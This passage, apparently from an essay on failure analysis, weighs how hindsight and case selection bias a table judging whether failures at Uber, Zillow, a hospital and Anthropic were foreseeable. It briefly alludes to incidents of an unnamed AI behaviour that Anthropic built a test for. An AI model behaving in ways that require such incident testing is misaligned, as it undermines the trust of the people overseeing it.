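Hindsight bias pushes these judgements towards "foreseen" and "foreseeable". The Uber and Zillow entries are the strongest because they are based on training, disciplinary records and warnings from before the event. The hospital entry is weaker because researchers compiled the count afterwards, and it shows that staff could have caught the surge early, not that they could have predicted it. Even the single "neither" is open to dispute, because Anthropic built a test for the behaviour within weeks of the incidents, which makes the test look obvious now.

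The choice of cases matters as much. These failures are well known because somebody investigated them and found causes to report. Failures that nobody noticed, or that investigators could not explain, are less likely to appear in the table and most likely to belong under "neither". The table also leaves out warnings about events that never happened, such as the bank's 199 memos.
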